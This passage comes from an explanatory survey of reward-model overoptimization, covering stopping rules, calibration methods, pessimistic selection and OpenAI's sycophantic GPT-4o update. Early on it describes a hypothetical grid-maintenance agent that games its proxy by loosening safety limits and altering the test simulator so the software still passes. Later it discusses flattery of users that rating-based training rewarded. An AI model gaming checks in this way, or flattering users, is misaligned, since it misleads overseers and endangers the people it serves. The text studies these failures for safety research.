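The requirement grows as p shrinks because the designer must choose the proxy before finding out which outcomes are possible. The proxy therefore has to rank a very long list of outcomes correctly, in case the best ones turn out to be unattainable.

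Marklund and colleagues describe how this could go wrong with an agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its proxy rewards it for having few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them. It also alters the simulator so that the software still passes the tests. The grid appears more reliable while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. Rasmussen had similarly denied that high availability was sufficient for safety in nuclear plants.

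The theorem's strongest assumption is that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning the reward of one gives no information about the others. Real reward models generalize, although imperfectly. A second theorem allows for this by grouping outcomes that have the same reward. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would still be huge, but their argument depends on the outcomes in each group being equally attainable. If one group contained every outcome in which the grid keeps running safely, a capable agent could almost always reach some outcome in it. Then p would be close to 1, and the theorem would require only about 4 bits.

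They also prove a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' law. However little information the designer can provide, some combination of proxy and optimization pressure produces a better expected outcome than the first baseline, as long as the best uninformed policies are not always equally good in practice. Moderate optimization can therefore help even where unlimited optimization would be catastrophic, which resembles the rise and fall of an overoptimization curve. But the theorems do not establish where the peak is or whether the decline after it is gradual or sudden.

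*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different assumption. In the simplest version of its model, the agent's values match human values in all but a small share of the possible states of the world. If people regard no state as perfect, a difference about a single state can be enough for catastrophe. The result shows that some values this close to human values would be catastrophic, not that training is likely to produce them. If people regard some states as perfect, catastrophe requires more differences. With 100 perfect states out of 1,000, for example, the agent's values must differ from human values on at least 101 states.

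Their example is a railway junction where an agent controls two trains. People value letting both trains go straight on at 0.9, diverting one at 0.7 or 0.4 depending on which, and diverting both, which causes a crash, at 0. The agent has the same values except that it values the crash at 1. The next table assumes initial probabilities of 1 per cent for a crash and 33 per cent for each of the other outcomes. Optimization multiplies each probability by e^(k × the agent's value), where k is the optimization pressure, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

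| Optimization pressure (k) | Average human value | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | 1% |
| 5 | 0.79 | 3% |
| 9 | 0.82 | 6% |
| 20 | 0.73 | 18% |
| 50 | 0.16 | 82% |

The average human value peaks at about k = 9, where a crash is already six times as likely as at the start. A developer who stopped there would get the best average result but a much more dangerous railway. If the highest acceptable probability of a crash were 3 per cent, the boundary would come well before the peak.

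Both models leave out much of how developers build and use AI systems. Marklund and colleagues assume that the objective never changes, but developers can collect new feedback and retrain the reward model. Developers also often stop training early and release a system with fixed parameters. Such a system does not explicitly maximize its old proxy after release, and Marklund and colleagues leave open under what conditions it would be safe.

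## Finding the turning point when true quality cannot be seen

Developers have to find the turning point again for each new reward model and method, usually with the proxy reward as their only score. They can't find it from that score, because the same proxy curve can occur with very different curves of true quality.

Best-of-n sampling gives the clearest example of why proxy scores alone cannot locate the turning point. On average, the selected output has a higher proxy score than a fraction n/(n + 1) of the starting policy's outputs, regardless of their true quality. A developer could plot this fraction against n before collecting any judgments of quality. The curve would be the same whether true quality rose throughout, fell throughout, or changed direction partway.

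Reinforcement learning has the same problem. In the earlier example of a question with three possible answers, the true reward rose and then fell. If answers A and B had swapped true rewards, the true reward would have kept rising, with the same proxy scores and training steps. In both versions the proxy reward rises more slowly after the path bends, so a slowdown means only that true quality might be about to fall. To learn more, a developer needs information from outside the proxy.

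### Stopping when the gains slow down

Karwowski and colleagues add an assumption about how wrong the proxy can be, measured by the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Suppose the developer is confident that this angle is no larger than θ. The rule is to stop before the first step for which

gain in proxy reward / distance moved < L sin θ

Here L is the gain per unit of distance when a policy moves straight in the proxy's direction. Distance is measured in a straight line between two policies' action frequencies, not as the square root of the KL divergence.

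The rule follows from the geometry. A step at an angle φ to the proxy's direction raises the proxy reward by L cos φ per unit of distance. The true reward may point up to θ farther away from the step, and a step lowers any reward that points more than 90 degrees away from it. The true reward can therefore fall when φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, or equivalently when cos φ < sin θ.

In the three-answer example, L is 0.75 and the true angle is 54 degrees, so the threshold is about 0.60. The first stretch of the path gains 0.75 per unit of distance, which is above the threshold, so the developer continues. After the bend, the gain drops to 0.14, so the developer stops there. The true reward at the bend is 0.61, the highest on the path, and stopping avoids the fall to 0.30.

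The same caution sacrifices true reward if A and B swap true rewards. The angle is then only 32 degrees, but the threshold is still 0.40, so even a developer who knew the exact angle would stop at the bend. The true reward there is 0.69, and continuing would have raised it to 1. Because the rule guards against every true reward within the assumed angle, it can stop optimization even when the actual true reward would have kept rising.

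Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on the same grids, trees and random networks in which they had measured how often the true reward falls. It prevented every fall, but on average it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the type and size of the environment. The losses were smaller when the angle was small. Without the rule, the true reward fell in only about a fifth of cases, and where it rose throughout, stopping early could only reduce it. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly when avoiding a fall is essential.

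The guarantee fails if the developer underestimates the angle. In the example, any assumed angle below 11 degrees puts the threshold under 0.14, so optimization continues to the end and the true reward falls to 0.30, as it would without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of the true reward, or from the learning algorithm and the amount of training data. The first approach requires some access to true quality, and the second requires a reliable theory of the reward model's errors.

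The angle is also a poor measure of error for a language model. If each possible answer is a single action, the calculation gives every answer equal weight, however unlikely the policy is to produce it. Most possible strings of text are gibberish, so the angle would mainly reflect how the two rewards score gibberish. The rule may be more useful for deciding when to collect more information about the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues propose methods that use the threshold this way, refining the proxy during optimization.

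### Scoring a calibration set

Khalaf and colleagues measure the true reward directly, but only once. Their method, HedgeTune, needs a calibration set of outputs with both a proxy score and a true score. From these it estimates r(u), the average true reward at proxy rank u. The turning point for best-of-n is where a small increase in n no longer changes the expected true reward:

∫ r(u) (1 + n ln u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0, taken from u = 0 to u = 1

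The expression in brackets is positive for the highest-ranked outputs (the top 8 per cent when n = 12) and negative for the rest. Increasing n moves probability from lower-ranked outputs to higher-ranked ones, and the equation holds at the n where the resulting gains and losses in true reward cancel.

Khalaf and colleagues illustrate this with a true reward proportional to u¹²(1 − u), scaled so that its maximum is 1, where u is an output's percentile in the proxy's ranking, expressed as a fraction. The reward peaks at about the 92nd percentile and drops to zero at the top. Under best-of-n, the expected true reward is proportional to n / [(n + 12)(n + 13)], which peaks where n² = 12 × 13, or n ≈ 12.5.

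| Outputs drawn (n) | Average proxy rank | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| 13 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.03 |

HedgeTune recovered this peak. It also located the peaks for the proxies that Khalaf and colleagues had deliberately made wrong for the top-scoring responses.

One calibration set is enough to estimate the result for every n, whereas Stiennon and colleagues had to collect new human judgements for each policy they tested. But the set has to include enough top-ranked outputs. At n = 1,000, most selected outputs come from the top 0.1 per cent of the ranking, and a calibration set of 2,000 would contain only two outputs from that range. Proxy scores are quick to compute, so a developer could rank a much larger sample and ask people to judge mainly the outputs near the top.

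HedgeTune also assumes that the curve has at most one turning point, which isn't guaranteed. An earlier example had a peak at n = 3 and a low at n = 20, and the equation holds at both. A developer who solved it numerically could find the low instead of the peak. Plotting the whole curve from the calibration scores avoids this mistake.

Khalaf and colleagues also studied more realistic proxies, with 44 million parameters, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. In some runs they reversed a quarter of the labels. When the true reward rose and then fell, they could find the best n and stop there. They could also use soft best-of-n, which draws n outputs and chooses among them at random, favouring those with higher proxy scores. With a well-chosen setting, the true reward reached the same peak and did not decline as n grew. When the proxy conflicted with the true reward from the start, the best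 setting was no optimization.

A larger reward model supplied the "true" scores in these experiments, for 12,600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Collecting 12.6 million human judgements for a calibration set would be impractical. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a stronger reward model, or a language model as a judge, when it is too expensive to run on every answer but can be used for a single calibration. The developer then finds the turning point in that model's scores.

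### Limiting how far selection can go

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, point out that it may be impossible to know the number of outputs per prompt, n, at which overoptimization begins, especially for an individual prompt. A calibration averaged over many prompts gives only one n for all of them. Huang and colleagues look for a selection method that stays safe however many outputs the developer draws.

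The proxy's typical error on the starting policy's outputs, ε, is the square root of the average squared difference between proxy and true reward. Best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely as before, so the average squared error can grow by at most a factor of n, and the typical error by at most √n. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, the typical error among selected outputs could be as high as 0.1 at n = 4 and 0.5 at n = 100. At n = 400 the limit reaches 1, the largest possible error, so a small ε no longer guarantees anything about the selected outputs.

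In best-of-n, a larger n gives the developer more good outputs to choose from but also weakens the protection against errors. Huang and colleagues separate the two. Their method, which they call inference-time pessimism, multiplies each output's starting probability by a weight:

w = (r − λ) / b if r is above λ, and 0 otherwise

Here r is the proxy reward and b sets the degree of caution. The cutoff λ makes the average weight equal to 1, so the new probabilities sum to 1. The method estimates λ from a batch of outputs. It then goes through outputs one at a time, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one accepted.

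Suppose the starting policy gives a worthless answer once in 1,000 tries, and the proxy scores that answer 1.0. Half of the other answers are good and score 0.8, and the other half are weak and score 0.4. With b = 0.2, the cutoff is about 0.4. The good answers get a weight of about 2, and the worthless one gets about 3.

| Selection method | Good answers | Weak answers | Worthless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
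| None | 49.95% | 49.95% | 0.1% |
| Best of 10 | 98.9% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Best of 1,000 | 37% | 0% | 63% |
| Best of 10,000 | under 0.01% | 0% | over 99.99% |
| Pessimistic, b = 0.2 | 99.7% | 0% | 0.3% |

Drawing more outputs does not change the last row, because the weight depends on the score and not on the number of outputs. However, best-of-10 does almost as well, and the pessimistic method requires the developer to choose b instead of n. The method fails if b is too small. At b = 0.0001, it would always choose the worthless answer.

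In theory, the best b is roughly ε/√C, where C measures how much more often a better policy would produce its answers than the starting policy. A developer could estimate ε by having people score a sample of ordinary outputs, which is easier than judging the rare, top-ranked ones. But C depends on which answers are truly good, so the developer usually doesn't know it. Huang and colleagues prove that for any b, performance stays above a certain level however many outputs the developer draws, though it can still decline if it starts well above that level.

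Tests of the pessimistic method used mathematics and science questions with known answers, four reward models and up to 8,192 outputs per question. The clearest benefit came with the smallest reward model on school mathematics problems. Ordinary best-of-8,192 lowered the accuracy of the starting model, Phi-3-Mini, by 5.6 per cent, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9 per cent. Across all tests with Phi-3-Mini, the pessimistic method had the higher average in eight of the twelve combinations of task and reward model, but many of the differences were not statistically significant.

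The comparison also favoured the pessimistic method, because Huang and colleagues reported its results with the best b but fixed n at 8,192 for best-of-n. Their theory predicts that best-of-n with a well-chosen n would do nearly as well on these tasks, where an answer is either right or wrong. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that pessimism protects a developer who draws too many outputs than that it improves on the answers from well-tuned best-of-n.

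### Softer selection for a robot

Khattar and colleagues tried soft best-of-n on the robot tasks that used a faulty simulator to choose among 75 candidate movements. They tested four degrees of softness across all 60 cases. The table compares ordinary best-of-75 with one of the better settings for each fault.

| Fault in the simulator | Completed without a violation | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
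| Arm too weak | 48.7% → 53.0% | 7.8% → 5.2% |
| Arm too responsive | 47.8% → 52.2% | 9.5% → 7.2% |
| Noisy positions | 44.5% → 45.8% | 9.8% → 8.2% |

Each percentage comes from 600 runs. If the runs are independent, the improvements in the first two rows are between 1.4 and 1.8 times their standard errors, and those in the last row are smaller. Picking favourable settings after seeing the results also makes the improvements look larger than they are. The softest setting lost most of the benefit of choosing among candidates, and no single setting was best for both measures under every fault.

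Khattar and colleagues also used accurate scores to recalibrate the simulator's two components, safety and progress, looking for the weights that would give the selected movements the highest accurate score. In the hardest human-safety tasks, where the arm was too responsive, the new weights raised the number of runs completed without a violation from 34 to 43 out of 50 and cut the number with a violation from six to two.

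The recalibration did not always help. For the two arm faults, the researchers fitted the weights on three cases and tested them on the other 57. When the arm was too responsive, the rates of completion without a violation and of violations both improved slightly. When it was too weak, completion without a violation fell from 54.2 to 48.8 per cent, and violations rose from 3.2 to 5.1 per cent. A developer who has true scores for only a few cases can therefore draw the wrong conclusion about the rest.

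Calibrating against an accurate average does not ensure that every part of the average improves. With noisy positions, the best-fitting weight for safety was zero, so the predictions of violations were not used, even though the fitting was meant to raise an accurate score that gave safety and progress equal importance. Completion without a violation rose from 45.5 to 47.7 per cent, but violations also rose, from 8.5 to 9.2 per cent.

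### The gold reward as a second proxy

The robot experiment had an accurate simulator for checking results. Developers of language models have no such simulator, and experiments on these models generally use another model's scores, called the gold reward, as the measure of true quality. The turning point they measure is where the proxy diverges from the gold reward, which can be far from where the gold reward diverges from people's interests.

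Gao and colleagues call this mismatch between the labels and what people actually intend the main limitation of their study. To see how much it could matter, suppose the gold reward under best-of-n follows the earlier formula, d(1 − 0.2d), and people's real interests follow d(1 − 0.4d).

| Distance d | KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward | People's interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 1.56 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
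| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 1.20 | −0.60 |

A developer who measured the gold reward perfectly would stop at a distance of 2.5, where that reward peaks. By then, people would be no better off than before optimization. Stopping at half that distance would have served them best, and it takes about 12 outputs per prompt instead of 1,400.

The gold peak is likely to come too late if the gold model and the proxy share mistakes. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, both models were versions of GPT-3, and the proxy was trained on the gold model's choices. If both overrate confident answers, for example, the gold reward will keep rising as the policy becomes more confident, even if the answers are getting worse. Gao and colleagues warn that correlation between reward models is one reason their results might not transfer to real settings. The peak could also come too early if the gold model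 wrongly gave low scores to an unfamiliar but useful style, because the gold reward would then fall when people saw no decline in quality.

Replacing the gold model with human labellers would remove its mistakes, but answers that only look right could still fool the labellers. People can also prefer an answer that turns out to be bad for them, in which case even a perfect record of their preferences would give the wrong turning point.

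### The GPT-4o update

The sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI released and withdrew in April 2025 shows how this can happen outside an experiment. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first explanation, which was that the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user may enjoy being agreed with and, a month later, regret a decision that the agreement encouraged.

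OpenAI's fuller account, published on 2 May 2025, describes the tests that had given favourable results before the release. The offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and OpenAI treats their scores as a proxy for how useful a model is. The trial with a small number of users was an A/B test, which measures thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use.

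The A/B test relied on the same kind of user rating that training had rewarded, so it was not an independent check. If users gave agreeable answers a thumbs-up, the ratings would push the policy toward agreement during training and then make the more agreeable model look better in the test. The other measures had a similar weakness, because people may also prefer flattering answers in side-by-side comparisons.

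The main warning came from the experienced staff who try each new model before launch, in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some of these testers felt that something was off, but they did not specifically identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but it had not yet made that work part of its launch process.

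OpenAI therefore had to weigh favourable numbers against the testers' unmeasured impression. It considered holding back the update but released it because users in the A/B test had responded well. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call" and said the testers had noticed a problem that its other measures missed. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B results are good.

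This is good evidence that several favourable measures can miss the same fault, but it can't show where a turning point lies. OpenAI did not publish the KL divergence between the old and new models or a measure of how far quality fell. Even if it had, one comparison would fit many curves. Suppose the new model were at a distance of 3 from the old one, and quality had fallen by 0.3. Using the best-of-n formula for simplicity, each of these curves passes through that point:

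| α | β | Distance of the peak | Height of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.033 | none | none |

A smaller version of the update would have been a real improvement in the first row, but any amount of the update would have done harm in the last row.

There may not have been a single overoptimization curve to find. Such a curve follows one policy as it is optimized harder against a fixed proxy, but OpenAI changed the reward, the data and the use of memory at the same time. To trace a curve, it would have needed a series of models trained with the same reward to different degrees, or with different weights on the user ratings. It would also have needed to measure sycophancy in each model, and preferably the effect on users over weeks rather than in a single conversation.

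Rasmussen described risk management as a control problem, in which people observe the actual state of a system, compare it with their objectives and correct the difference. He wrote that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel," and asked whether decision makers have information about the system's actual state and can compare it with the limits they are supposed to respect. OpenAI's testers had noticed a change, but the company had no measure of sycophancy to compare with a limit.
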